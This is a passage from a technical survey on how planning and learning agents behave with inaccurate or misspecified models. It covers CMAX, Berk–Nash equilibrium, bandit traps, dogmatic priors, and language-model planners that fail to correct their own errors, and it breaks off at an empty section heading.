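Unlike CMAX, CMAX++ does not need a route free of known errors, but it does need an optimistic model, one that never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal. This means V̂*(s) ≤ V*(s) for every state s, where V̂* is the lowest cost to the goal according to the model and V* is the true lowest cost. A model in which the dumbbell is light satisfies this condition, because extra weight can only make the task harder. Under this assumption, CMAX++ reaches the goal within |S|³ steps in each repetition. For 25 states, that is 15,625 steps, an even looser guarantee than the one for CMAX.

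An agent is more likely to discover an optimistic error in its model than a pessimistic one, because acting on an optimistic error exposes it. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 10 steps through a gate or in 30 steps by going round. If its model shows a locked gate as open, the robot walks to the gate, finds it locked, and goes round. If the gate is 4 steps away, the mistake adds 8 steps to the first trip and none to later ones. If the model shows an open gate as locked, the robot goes round every time and wastes 20 steps on each trip. Because it never tries the gate, none of its predictions fail and it has no reason to replan.

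*PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) proves that a single pessimistic error can make an otherwise perfect model useless. For example, suppose an agent faces a long wall with one gate and a reward on the far side. Its model is correct except that it shows solid wall where the gate is. Even if the agent knows that the model contains exactly one error, it doesn't know where, so it has to test the wall section by section, as it would with no model. With 1,000 sections, it may run into 999 of them before it finds the gate.

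Initial optimism is not enough to prevent this. If the model also shows a false gate elsewhere, it predicts that the agent can reach the reward, so the agent tries that route. Once the agent corrects that error, it has only the useless model of an unbroken wall. Jiang therefore requires the model to stay optimistic no matter which subset of its errors the agent corrects.

Vemula and colleagues require only the robot's initial model to be optimistic, although they require this at every state. This assumption rules out the false gate, because a robot at the real gate would be closer to its goal than the model predicted. But it is too weak to support another of their claims, that CMAX++ eventually finds the cheapest route. Suppose a lift has two buttons. The left one takes the robot to its goal in 1 step, the right one takes it to a floor 20 steps from the goal, and the stairs reach the goal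 in 5 steps. The model is correct except that it swaps the two buttons. The lowest cost from the lift is 1 both in the model and in reality, so the assumption holds.

If the robot's cost estimates start out equal to the model's, it presses the right-hand button on its first trip, ends up on the wrong floor, and stores a cost of 21 for that button. Because the model also predicts a cost of 21 for the left-hand button, the robot takes the stairs from then on and never discovers the 1-step route. Jiang's condition excludes this model, because correcting the right-hand button alone raises the lowest cost from 1 to 5. Vemula and colleagues also state their assumption informally, saying that a planner should never be "pleasantly surprised" by the environment, and this version excludes the model too.

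An optimistic model doesn't guarantee that plain CMAX will have the route it needs, either. In a blog post, *CMAX* (2020), Vemula suggested that it does, at least for a robot that plans all the way to the goal. The dumbbell is a counterexample because treating it as light is optimistic, yet every route to the taller table involves a lift that the robot may already have flagged.

When his stricter condition holds, Jiang shows that an agent can learn a nearly optimal way of acting in a number of trial runs that does not depend on the number of states. If the agent repairs each error it finds, the number of runs grows roughly as

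|X|(|X| + log(1/δ))H⁴/ε³

where H is the length of a run, ε the permitted shortfall in reward, and δ the permitted chance of failure. If the agent avoids errors, as CMAX does, H⁴ becomes H². Doubling the length of the task then multiplies the number of runs by 4 instead of 16. But the agent may have to settle for less. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that passing through the gate will transport the agent straight to the reward. An agent that repairs this error can still use the gate and walk the rest of the way, whereas an agent that avoids the error gives up the gate altogether.

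Jiang also proves that the agent must alternate between planning and acting to keep the number of runs independent of the number of states. No algorithm can do this if the agent collects all its real experience before it consults the model, even when the model stays optimistic, because the agent needs the model to work out which places are worth testing. The results concern models with few errors in a very large space, which Jiang concedes may be unrealistic. They also assume that the agent can start again after each run, which CMAX does not need.

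Optimism can also mislead a planner, because the more thoroughly it searches a model, the more likely it is to find places where the model makes actions look better than they are. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) cites several earlier studies in which plans that were optimal in a learned model exploited its inaccuracies and slowed learning. The agent must fail at least once to discover each such error. CMAX and CMAX++ can recover from these failures because Vemula and colleagues assume that the goal remains reachable from every state. That assumption doesn't hold if a failure can destroy the robot, as when the supposed gate opens onto a cliff.

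### Replanning since 2021

These results date from 2018 to 2021, and researchers have since extended the idea in several ways. CMAX itself is still in use. *A Contact-Driven Framework for Manipulating in the Blind* (2025) uses it in a robot that works without vision and finds obstacles by touch. The planner rules out moves known to be impossible and adds a smaller penalty to moves through space that is probably occupied.

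That smaller penalty lets the robot avoid some errors before it meets them. *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (2025) uses an estimate of how far each action's real result will differ from the prediction. *ActivePusher* (2025) describes a similar method for a robot that pushes objects, in which the planner favours actions whose results the model predicts with confidence. In simulated tests with 100 random problems per task, this raised the success rate and kept the robot closer to its planned path. More accurate models also raised the success rate, so accuracy still mattered when the planner avoided doubtful predictions.

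Vemula returned to revising the model in a 2022 thesis, *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees on Task Completeness*. Its last algorithm, TOMS, changes the model to improve task performance rather than reduce prediction error. In tests where the robot could not start over, TOMS did better than the usual methods of fitting the model to data.

Recent tests of learned world models, which are neural networks trained to predict the results of actions, suggest that replanning sometimes makes up for poor search rather than a false model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) reports 600 episodes of two navigation tasks. The standard planner failed in 179 episodes after one plan, but in only 33 after up to three. A planner that searched the same models better failed in only 19 after two plans, so much of what replanning had fixed was poor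 search. In a task called Push-T, three rounds of replanning reduced one model's failures only from 23 to 19 out of 150.

To replan around an error, an agent must also notice it. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) examines 52 failures of a world model in a task with a simulated cube. In 35 of them, the model's estimate of the final cost rose more than fivefold after the robot acted and observed the result. The other 17 showed no such jump, so a robot that relied on it to detect failures would have missed about a third of them.

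Language models that plan by assuming facts they have not observed face a similar problem. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) tests such planners in a text game called Coin Collector. In 809 of 3,953 planning rounds, a move led to a different room from the one named in the plan. The agent continued anyway because it was following only the directions. In 805 of those rounds, the game rejected a later action in the same plan, so the false assumption usually became apparent, though not immediately.

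*OPINE-World* (2026) describes a stricter check for an agent whose model is a computer program. The agent compares every outcome with the program's prediction and abandons the plan at the first mismatch. It keeps the outcome as a counterexample and uses it to find and repair the faulty part of the program. CMAX would instead flag the mispredicted action and plan around it.

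## Learning when the truth is not among the hypotheses

An agent that repairs its model can only replace it with another model it can represent. The heater's controller can store any number as ĝ, but if a window is open, no value of ĝ makes its formula correct at every power setting. Such an agent is misspecified. No amount of data will give it a true model, but data will still change what it believes and does, and not always for the better.

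The standard account of learning from data is Bayesian updating. The agent starts by giving each hypothesis a probability. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how probable the observation would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose an agent bets on whether an event will happen on each trial. The event's true chance is 0.5, but the agent allows only two possibilities, 0.2 and 0.6. The odds in favour of 0.6 triple each time the event happens, because 0.6/0.2 = 3, and halve each time it doesn't, because 0.4/0.8 = 1/2. The two results are about equally common, and one of each multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the agent starts with even odds and the event happens in 10 of the first 20 trials, the odds reach about 58 to 1. If it happens in 50 of the first 100, they reach about 640 million to 1, and the agent is practically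 certain that the chance is 0.6 when it is 0.5.

### The nearest hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions a misspecified learner's belief ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. They are the ones with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

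Here p(x) is the true probability of outcome x, q(x) is the probability that the hypothesis gives it, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis is exactly right and positive otherwise. For the two hypotheses about the bet, it is

- for 0.2: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.223
- for 0.6: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.020

The logarithm of the odds grows by this difference, 0.203, on an average trial. Even a tiny difference would eventually make one hypothesis far more probable than the other, because it adds up over trials.

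If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent's belief may never settle. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.5, but the agent allows only 0.4 and 0.6. Each occurrence multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5, and each non-occurrence divides them by 1.5. Since both are equally likely, the agent swings endlessly between near-certainty of one hypothesis and near-certainty of the other. Berk also gives an example in which belief does not converge.

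*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) later extended the theorem to hypotheses that no finite list of numbers can describe. But such theorems usually assume that at least one hypothesis allows for whatever happens. If the mains supply fails and every hypothesis gave that a probability of zero, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero, so it gives the agent no new belief.

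A false belief harms the agent only on some bets. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the event happens, and the true chance is 0.5. At a price of 0.55, an agent that has settled on 0.6 expects to gain 0.05 per ticket but loses 0.05 on average, or about 50 over a thousand tickets. The results are evidence against 0.6, but they are stronger evidence against 0.2, its only other hypothesis, so it keeps believing 0.6. At a price of 0.4, the same agent buys and gains 0.1 per ticket on average, just as it would if it knew the true chance. Its false belief leads it to the wrong choice only when the price is between 0.5 and 0.6.

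At a price of 0.55, learning makes the agent's decisions worse. When it starts with even odds, it predicts a chance of 0.4 and rightly declines to buy. If the event happens in five of the first ten trials, the odds in favour of 0.6 reach 7.6 to 1, the prediction rises just above 0.55, and the agent starts to buy. The hypothesis it has nearly abandoned, 0.2, was further from the truth but gave the right decision. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts, but does not measure what the agent stands to gain or lose by acting on it.

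### When actions shape the data

The bettor sees the same events whether or not it buys a ticket. More often, an agent's actions affect what it observes. The nearest hypothesis then depends on how the agent acts, which depends on what it believes.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define the points at which this circle can come to rest. An agent is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

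1. Every action it takes is the best one according to its belief.
2. Its belief gives probability only to the hypotheses nearest to the truth, judged by the data that those actions produce.

The second condition weights each action by how often the agent takes it. Actions the agent never takes have no weight, so a false belief about them can persist untested. Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one equilibrium always exists when the sets of actions and outcomes are finite, and that if behaviour settles, it settles at an equilibrium. The definition also covers several agents who affect one another.

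The heater with an open window has such a resting point. Each unit of power adds 2 degrees and the window takes away 10, so u units bring the room to 2u − 10 degrees above the outside temperature. The target is 20 degrees above. The controller's formula for the warming is still ĝu, but now it resets ĝ each evening to match the latest reading. If it starts with 10 units, the room warms by 10 degrees and the controller sets ĝ to 1. The next evening it applies 20 units, the room warms by 30 degrees, and it sets ĝ to 1.5. It then applies 13.3 units, followed by 16, and the power approaches 15 units, which gives exactly the target temperature.

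The estimate approaches 4/3 instead of the true value of 2 because it includes the effect of the window. This is also why it leads to the right power. If someone now asks for 30 degrees, the controller will apply 22.5 units, overshoot by 5 degrees, and have to learn again.

### Wrong estimates and right actions

In 1973 the control engineers Karl Åström and Björn Wittenmark showed that the same thing can happen with random disturbances. Their self-tuning regulator re-estimates a simple model at every step by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the total squared prediction error. It then applies the control that would be best if those estimates were true.

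Suppose y is a machine's deviation from its target, u is the regulator's correction, and e is a series of independent random shocks, with

y(t+1) = 0.9y(t) + u(t) + e(t+1) − 0.5e(t)

Nine-tenths of each deviation carries over to the next step, but half of each shock reverses itself. The regulator's model omits this reversal and has y(t+1) equal to αy(t) + u(t) plus an unpredictable shock. The regulator estimates α and applies u = −αy to cancel the deviation it predicts.

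The estimate can settle only when each deviation is uncorrelated with the next, because otherwise a different α would predict better. This happens at α = 0.4, the true 0.9 less the missing 0.5. Each deviation then consists only of the latest shock, which no regulator could have foreseen. If an engineer had fixed α at its true value of 0.9, the regulator would have overcorrected, and the variance of the deviations would have been 25% higher. The wrong α does better because its error offsets the model's false assumption. Åström and Wittenmark's result applies if the estimates settle and the regulator has enough adjustable numbers, but they did not prove that the estimates always settle.

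The errors in a false model don't always cancel. Esponda and Pouzo compare two people who don't understand that tax rates rise with income. Suppose the tax on an income of z is z²/200. Someone earning 40 pays 8, an average rate of 20%, but would pay about 40% on any extra income. One person assumes that tax is a fixed share of income, learns that the share is 20%, and works too hard because they underestimate the tax on extra income. The other assumes that tax follows a straight line that need not start at zero. The best-fitting line has a slope of 40%, so this person works exactly the right amount. Both people learn as well as their false models allow. The second succeeds because how hard to work depends only on the slope at the present income, which a straight line can match.

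### Learning that never settles

Some misspecified agents never settle on one action. *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) gave an early example, in which a seller switches between two prices forever. In a version by Esponda and Pouzo, the seller sells an average of 34 items at a price of 2 and 2 items at a price of 10, so average revenue is 68 at the lower price and 20 at the higher one. The seller assumes that average sales at price x are a − bx, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits average sales at both prices, 42 − 4x, lies outside those limits.

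If the seller's data come almost entirely from the low price, the best fit is 40 − 3x. It correctly predicts 34 sales at the low price but predicts 10 at the high one. That would bring in a revenue of 100, so the seller raises the price. If the data come almost entirely from the high price, one of the best fits is 37 − 3.5x. It predicts a revenue of 60 at the low price and 20 at the high one, so the seller lowers the price again. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the seller charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other.

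In that mixture the average revenue is 66.7, 2% below the best possible, so endless switching can be nearly harmless. The seller also predicts this average correctly and therefore cannot tell from total revenue that anything is wrong.

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that the proportions in which an agent takes its actions may settle even when the actions don't. In their first example, an agent chooses between two actions without realising that its choice affects the outcome. Whichever action it favours produces evidence for the other, so it ends up taking each half the time. It loses nothing, because both actions have the same true payoff. In another example, with three actions, even the proportions cycle. The paper also proves that if the model has only one adjustable number, the agent's belief settles under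 fairly mild conditions, although its actions may not.

Patience can make the switching costly. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) adds a middle price to Nyarko's problem. Both hypotheses predict the same profit at this price, so charging it teaches the seller nothing. The middle price is the best one, with a true profit of −0.3 on the paper's scale, against −1.3 for the high and low prices. An impatient seller eventually settles on it. A patient seller never settles on it, because it expects to profit later from finding out which hypothesis is true. Neither is true, so it keeps experimenting forever and loses 1 point per unit of time compared with charging the middle price. If one of the hypotheses had been true, patience would have helped the seller find the best price.

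### Learning that makes things worse

In *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) describe a team member who overrates their own ability. The team's results disappoint them, and they conclude that their teammates are less able than they had thought. The team member then takes more control of the work, the results get worse, and their opinion of their teammates falls further.

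A simplified version of their mathematics shows how far this can go. Let average output be

a + φ − ½|e − φ|

where a is the agent's ability, φ is the quality of the conditions it works in, and e is its action. The best action matches the conditions, and each unit of mismatch costs half a point. Ability and conditions are both really 0, but the agent is certain that its ability is 1.

The agent starts with the best action, 0. It expects an output of 1 and gets 0. Since it will not doubt its ability, it blames the conditions and concludes that φ = −0.67, because 1 − 0.67 − 0.33 = 0. It therefore changes its action to −0.67. Moving away from the best action lowers output, and the agent needs a still lower φ to explain the fall. The table assumes that the agent keeps each action long enough for random noise to average out.

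| Action | Actual output | Conditions that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| −0.67 | −0.33 | −1.11 |
| −1.11 | −0.56 | −1.41 |
| −2 (the limit) | −1 | −2 |

When its belief is −2, the agent predicts its output correctly, so it has no reason to change that belief. It loses 1 point in every period, entirely because it acted on what it learned. If it had been unable to change its action, its belief would have stopped at −0.67 and its output would have stayed at 0.

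The larger the loss from a mismatch, the further the agent goes wrong. If the agent loses 0.9 points for each unit of mismatch, it ends at −10 and loses 9 points per period. Heidhues and colleagues prove this pattern for a wide class of problems in which the best action depends on conditions and either barely depends on ability or depends on it in the opposite way.

Underconfidence does much less damage. An agent that believes its ability is −1 does better than it expected and concludes that conditions are good. Acting on that conclusion lowers its output, which corrects part of the error. If each unit of mismatch lowers output by half a point, the agent's belief settles at φ = 0.67 and it loses 0.33. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, for output functions of this form, an underconfident agent never loses more than the amount by which it underrates itself, whereas an overconfident agent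 can lose any multiple of its error.

Overconfidence is harmless in the long run if ability and conditions affect output only through a single combined quantity. Suppose the right amount of effort depends on the team's total ability. A member who overrates their own ability by 1 point will come to underrate the others by 1 point, get the total right, and choose the right effort. The heater's false ĝ worked for the same reason.

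Laboratory evidence supports the theory. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that overconfident participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs, and that letting a biased person experiment and gather new information was sometimes counterproductive.

### Which false models persist

So far, the agent has never questioned its set of hypotheses. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) considers an agent that uses one model and keeps a rival in reserve. The agent calculates the probability of all the data observed to date under each model, and switches when the rival's probability exceeds the current model's by more than a set factor, such as 20.

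This would rescue the bettor. If the rival model puts the chance at 0.5, the logarithm of the ratio grows by 0.020 per trial on average, and the ratio should reach 20 in the rival's favour after about 150 trials. Ba proves that a false model can survive against every possible rival, including the truth, only if it can lead the agent to actions whose results it predicts exactly. Surviving against only slightly different rivals is just as demanding, because moving an imperfect model's predictions a little towards the truth improves them. Less accurate models can survive if the agent considers only rivals of the same type, such as other straight lines.

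Even if some settings of its model predict exactly, an agent may switch to the true model before it has learned to predict well. To prevent this, the agent's model must also start with enough probability on those settings. If that probability is w, the data can never be more than 1/w times as probable under the true model as under the agent's model, as long as the agent keeps to actions whose results those settings predict. With w = 0.1, the ratio is at most 10, so an agent with a switching factor of 20 never switches to the true model.

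This can favour simple false models over complicated true ones. A true model with many possible settings may give the correct ones little probability at the start, and a run of unlucky data can then make the agent abandon the model. Ba also finds that overconfidence can survive against any rival model, but that in a wide range of cases underconfidence cannot. Overconfidence, the more harmful of the two errors that Heidhues and colleagues studied, is therefore harder to dislodge.

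Models can also compete through the success of the agents that use them. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020) describes work by Drew Fudenberg and Giacomo Lanzani in which more successful models spread through a population. According to Ba, they found that an established false model can resist a variant that fits the data better but leads to worse actions. In the bet, for example, agents that consider only a chance of 0.2 never buy at a price of 0.55 and lose nothing. If a few of them also start to consider 0.6, their model will fit the data better, but they will buy tickets and lose money.

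When agents compete, one with a false model can do better than it would with a true one. Suppose two firms with no costs choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both know this, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose the first firm wrongly believes that each extra unit lowers the price by only 0.5, and estimates the rest of the formula from the prices it sees. If the second firm knows what kind of rival it faces, they settle at outputs of 6 and 3. The price is 3, as the first firm predicts, and it earns 18. Its false belief makes it produce more than a well-informed firm would, and its rival responds by producing less. But two firms with this false belief would each produce 4.8 and earn only 11.5.

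*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2025) analyses this kind of competition. It gives conditions under which a false model can displace a true one only if its users still have something to learn, as the first firm learns the rest of its formula. It also shows that newcomers with a false model may do well against the established population only once there are many of them, because what they infer depends on which opponents they have faced.

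### Guarantees without a true hypothesis

One proposed safeguard is to learn more slowly. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen tested it in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). Their linear models assumed that random errors were equally large everywhere, but the size of the errors in the data varied. Ordinary Bayesian updating got worse as the data grew, giving its probability to ever more complicated models. They showed that the standard theorems about misspecified learning do not cover this problem.

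Their remedy, SafeBayes, raises the chance that each hypothesis gave to an observation to a power η before multiplying, so a value below 1 weakens all the evidence. The method chooses η from the data and tends to make it small when ordinary updating fails to concentrate on similar hypotheses. They call the results on their data encouraging.

This would not help the bettor. With η = 0.1, the odds in favour of 0.6 take ten times as many trials to grow by the same factor. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, prove that weakening the evidence in this way leads to the same final belief as ordinary updating when there are finitely many hypotheses and a single nearest one.

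They study an updating rule that Phillips and Edwards introduced in 1966. It is slow in a different way, because the agent moves only part of the way towards the Bayesian answer:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian belief

The fraction γ shrinks as observations accumulate, for instance as 1/n at the nth observation. The bettor's belief then settles at a probability of 3/4 for the 0.6 hypothesis and 1/4 for the 0.2 one. The bettor therefore predicts 3/4 × 0.6 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is the true probability, so it makes the right decision at every price.

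Belief in the 0.6 hypothesis stays near 3/4 because a full Bayesian update from there would raise it to 0.9 if the event happens and lower it to 0.6 if it doesn't. These are equally far from 0.75, so small steps towards them cancel out. An ordinary Bayesian takes the whole step each time, so one occurrence moves its odds from 3 to 9, and a non-occurrence then brings them back only to 4.5.

In general, this agent's predictions converge to the mixture of its hypotheses that is nearest to the truth. The proof assumes finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, a γ that shrinks at a suitable rate, and independent observations that the agent's actions don't affect, so it doesn't apply to the overconfident team member. A mixture also can't go beyond the hypotheses it combines, so if the true chance were 0.7, the bettor's prediction would stop at 0.6.

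The slower method also leaves an agent uncertain when certainty would be correct. Suppose a test is positive for two-thirds of faulty parts, but an inspector believes it is positive for 90% of faulty parts and 10% of sound ones. After many tests of a faulty part, a Bayesian inspector becomes certain that it is faulty, while an inspector using the slower method settles at 71% confidence. If the inspector swaps the two figures, the Bayesian becomes certain that the part is sound, while the slower learner still gives a 29% chance that it is faulty.

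An agent can also use hypotheses that describe the world only in part. The bettor might consider the hypothesis that the chance lies between 0.45 and 0.65, without assigning probabilities to the values in that range. This hypothesis is true, even though none of the bettor's hypotheses gives the exact chance. If the bettor prepares for the worst case within the range, it correctly declines a ticket priced at 0.55 and correctly buys one at 0.4. It also declines a ticket at 0.48, which would have gained it 0.02 on average.

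Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this idea under the name infra-Bayesianism. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), each hypothesis assigns to every decision a convex set of probability distributions, which is a set that contains all mixtures of its members. At each step, the environment can follow any distribution in the set, and which one it follows may depend on the agent's past actions. The agent doesn't need to know how that distribution is determined.

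Appel and Kosoy's bounds limit the agent's regret, measured against what it could have guaranteed if it had known from the start which hypothesis was true. One of the hypotheses must still be true, but a hypothesis that leaves much unspecified is easier to get right, though it guarantees less. The bounds improve on earlier ones for two standard classes of problem. They are not tight, but they determine in which problems regret can grow as time raised to a power below 1, so that the average regret per step shrinks to zero. They do not address how much computation the agent would need.

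## How a false model can survive experience

An agent can keep a false model even when the truth is among the hypotheses it considers. It may never make the observation that would reveal the error, may disregard that observation, or may make it only after a mistake it cannot undo.

### Options the agent never tries

Suppose an agent chooses between two options in every round. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays 0.8, but the agent is convinced it pays 0.3. If the agent takes whatever looks best for the next round, it always takes the first option and earns 0.3 less per round than it could, or 300 points less over a thousand rounds. Like the robot whose map showed an open gate as locked, it never sees a prediction fail, because it never tries the option it is wrong about.

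Thinking further ahead helps only if the agent has some doubt. Suppose it gives the second option a 10% chance of yielding 0.8 and a 90% chance of yielding 0.3, and one try would settle the question. The expected yield of that try is 0.35, which is 0.15 less than the first option's 0.5. But the agent also has a 10% chance of gaining 0.3 in every later round, which is worth 0.03 per round, so the try is worthwhile if more than five rounds follow it. If the agent were certain that the second option yields 0.3, it would expect no later gain, and no number of future rounds would justify a try.

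Doubt is not always enough, because an agent can give up on a good option after bad luck. Suppose the second option pays 1 or nothing, and the agent thinks its chance of paying is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.3. The expected payment is 0.55, so even a short-sighted agent tries it. If the first try pays nothing, the agent lowers its probability that the chance is 0.8 to 2/9, and the expected payment falls to 0.41. The agent then goes back to the sure 0.5 for good. If the true chance is 0.8, this happens on the first try one time in five.

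Economists call this kind of problem a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine, because a gambler learns what an arm pays only by pulling it. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied it to a seller who doesn't know how customers will respond to different prices. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) explain in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the truth, at least when there is a finite list of prices to choose from. The seller values present profits above future ones, so further experiments can cost more than they are expected to bring in. In 1984 Andrew McLennan showed that the same thing can happen when the seller may charge any price in a range.

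In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a seller doesn't know which of two demand curves is true. The chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both curves give 0.5 at a price of 1, so a seller who charges that price learns nothing about which is true. Suppose a short-sighted seller gives the second curve a probability of 2/3. Averaging the curves with these probabilities gives 1 − 0.5p, so expected revenue per customer is p(1 − 0.5p), which is highest at p = 1. The seller therefore keeps charging 1 and earns an average of 0.5 per customer forever, although the best price would earn about 0.54 if the first curve is true and 0.53 if the second is. The patient seller in the previous section made the opposite mistake and never stopped experimenting.

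### False beliefs about other people

Other people's reactions are often the part of the environment that an agent never tests. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, describe situations in which each player acts optimally given their beliefs about the others, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. The players may still be wrong about what would happen if one of them acted differently. Berk–Nash equilibrium is looser because it also allows beliefs that don't fit what the players observe.

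For example, a worker who thinks that asking for a raise would get her fired doesn't ask. She correctly predicts that she will keep her job at her present pay. If her employer would have agreed to the raise, she never finds out. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such untested beliefs "superstitions".

She may be able to find the error by reasoning. If she knows that replacing her would cost the employer more than the raise, she can infer that dismissal is unlikely. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) narrows the original definition by letting players use what they know about one another's payoffs. This removes only superstitions that conflict with what the players already know.

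### Even an ideal learner can be stuck

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every computable environment, may never correct some errors, because some starting probabilities can keep it following almost any policy, however bad.

Let π be any computable policy, let ξ be an ordinary mixture of all computable environments, weighted by their probabilities, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent departs from π, ν gives zero reward from then on. They set the starting odds of ν against ξ at 1 to ε, where ε is small.

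While the agent follows π, both environments give every observation the same probability, so the odds never change. If the agent departs from π, it expects nothing from ν and at most 1 from ξ, so the departure is worth at most

ε/(1 + ε) < ε

The agent therefore sticks to π as long as it expects π to yield a reward greater than ε. With ε = 0.01, it assigns 99% probability to any departure being ruinous. If π yields a reward of 0.02 per step, the agent won't risk a departure that might have yielded 1. Leike and Hutter call these starting probabilities a "dogmatic prior". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to agents that consider other classes of environments.

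The agent gives every computable environment some probability, including the true one, and it would change its mind if it ever left π and survived. If an agent only predicts, and sees the same data whatever it predicts, a poor choice of starting probabilities adds only a limited number of errors. But an agent that acts can avoid the data that would correct it, and so can keep its initial bias forever.

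A dogmatic prior is contrived, since someone has to build the threat around a particular policy. The theorem shows that unlimited intelligence and an open mind don't guarantee that an agent will correct a false model, but it doesn't show that reasonable starting probabilities would usually prevent correction.

### Evidence the agent discounts

Some reluctance to change a belief is sensible, because a plan can fail even when the belief behind it is true. Suppose a planner is 99% sure that a recipe is right. A wrong recipe always fails, but clumsy execution makes even a right one fail half the time. Each failure then halves the odds that the recipe is right, so it takes seven failures to bring them from 99 to 1 down to less than even. A planner that is still 99% sure after twenty failures is ignoring the evidence.

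*Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that repeated its mistakes after being told that its plan had failed. The planner was a small language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, working in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and turn them into other items. A player needs an iron ingot to get an iron nugget, but the model planned to mine the nugget with iron ore and a crafting table. Lee and colleagues told it that the attempt had failed, listed what it had been carrying, and showed it the correct requirements for similar items, but it gave the same wrong requirements again. In another test, it explained the failure by saying that it had no iron ore, although the list it was given included two pieces, and it again chose to mine the nugget.

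Their agent, XENON, takes the job of correction away from the language model. An ordinary program keeps a record of what each item requires and of which actions have worked. It learns only whether each attempt succeeded, and it revises the record as follows:

1. It counts the successes and failures of each action for each item. Once an action has at least two more failures than successes, the program removes it from the choices it gives the language model.
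2. If all three possible actions (mining, crafting and smelting) have failed in this way, the program concludes that the requirements are wrong.
3. It replaces them with the requirements of similarly named items that the agent has already obtained, and asks for larger quantities after each further revision.
4. When the agent finally obtains the item, the program records what the agent used.

The program discards a false requirement after six failures if it has had no successes. If several revisions don't help, it also treats the item as possibly nonexistent and stops requiring it for anything else.

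Lee and colleagues tested each half of this method in a text version of the game where valid actions always work. The table gives the share of 67 items whose requirements the agent had learned correctly after 3,000 steps. The last column is for a version of the game in which the researchers changed many requirements and actions to conflict with the model's existing assumptions.

| Requirements corrected by | Actions corrected by | Usual rules | Changed rules |
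|---|---|---|---|
| XENON's program | XENON's program | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| XENON's program | Language model | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Language model | XENON's program | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.46 | 0.11 |

The language model corrected actions well under the usual rules, where its background knowledge was reliable, but failed when the rules contradicted that knowledge. The program did equally well in both cases because it used the results of the attempts.

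In two versions of the game with less reliable control of the character, XENON reached about 0.6 and 0.9. A language model that corrected itself reached about 0.4 in both, no better than an agent with no way of correcting requirements. Self-correction did help in a simpler cooking game, where the agent using it succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 9% for the agent without correction and 100% for XENON.

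XENON can learn only from attempts it can carry out. In the version with the weakest control, it could not gather the quantities of material needed for its tests, and it learned none of the requirements for items made with redstone, one of the game's materials. It never obtained those items, although it succeeded 75% of the time when Lee and colleagues gave it the true requirements. XENON also overrules the language model's beliefs without changing them.

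The agent in *CoEx* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) also uses a written record, but a language model selects what goes into it. The agent divides a task into smaller goals. After each one, a program updates the known locations of objects, and the language model checks what happened and writes down any new facts. In one household task, the agent had to throw away two bars of soap and repeatedly failed to pick up the first. It recorded that something might be preventing it from taking that bar, and tried the second one instead. It succeeded after putting down a soap bottle, which suggests that it had failed earlier because its hands were full. The record was probably wrong about the cause, but it stopped the agent from repeating the same action.

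CoEx succeeded in 93% of tasks in a simulated household, compared with 62% for ReAct, a standard design in which one language model alternates between reasoning and acting. WALL-E reached 95%, but it had already learned its rules from many earlier attempts. In a set of text adventures, CoEx completed 56% of the intermediate steps on average and ReAct 36%, although ReAct did better in several games. These comparisons are weaker evidence that a written record helps than Lee and colleagues' table, because CoEx also differs from ReAct in how it plans. Both studies used small models that are now old.

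### Discounted evidence in later systems

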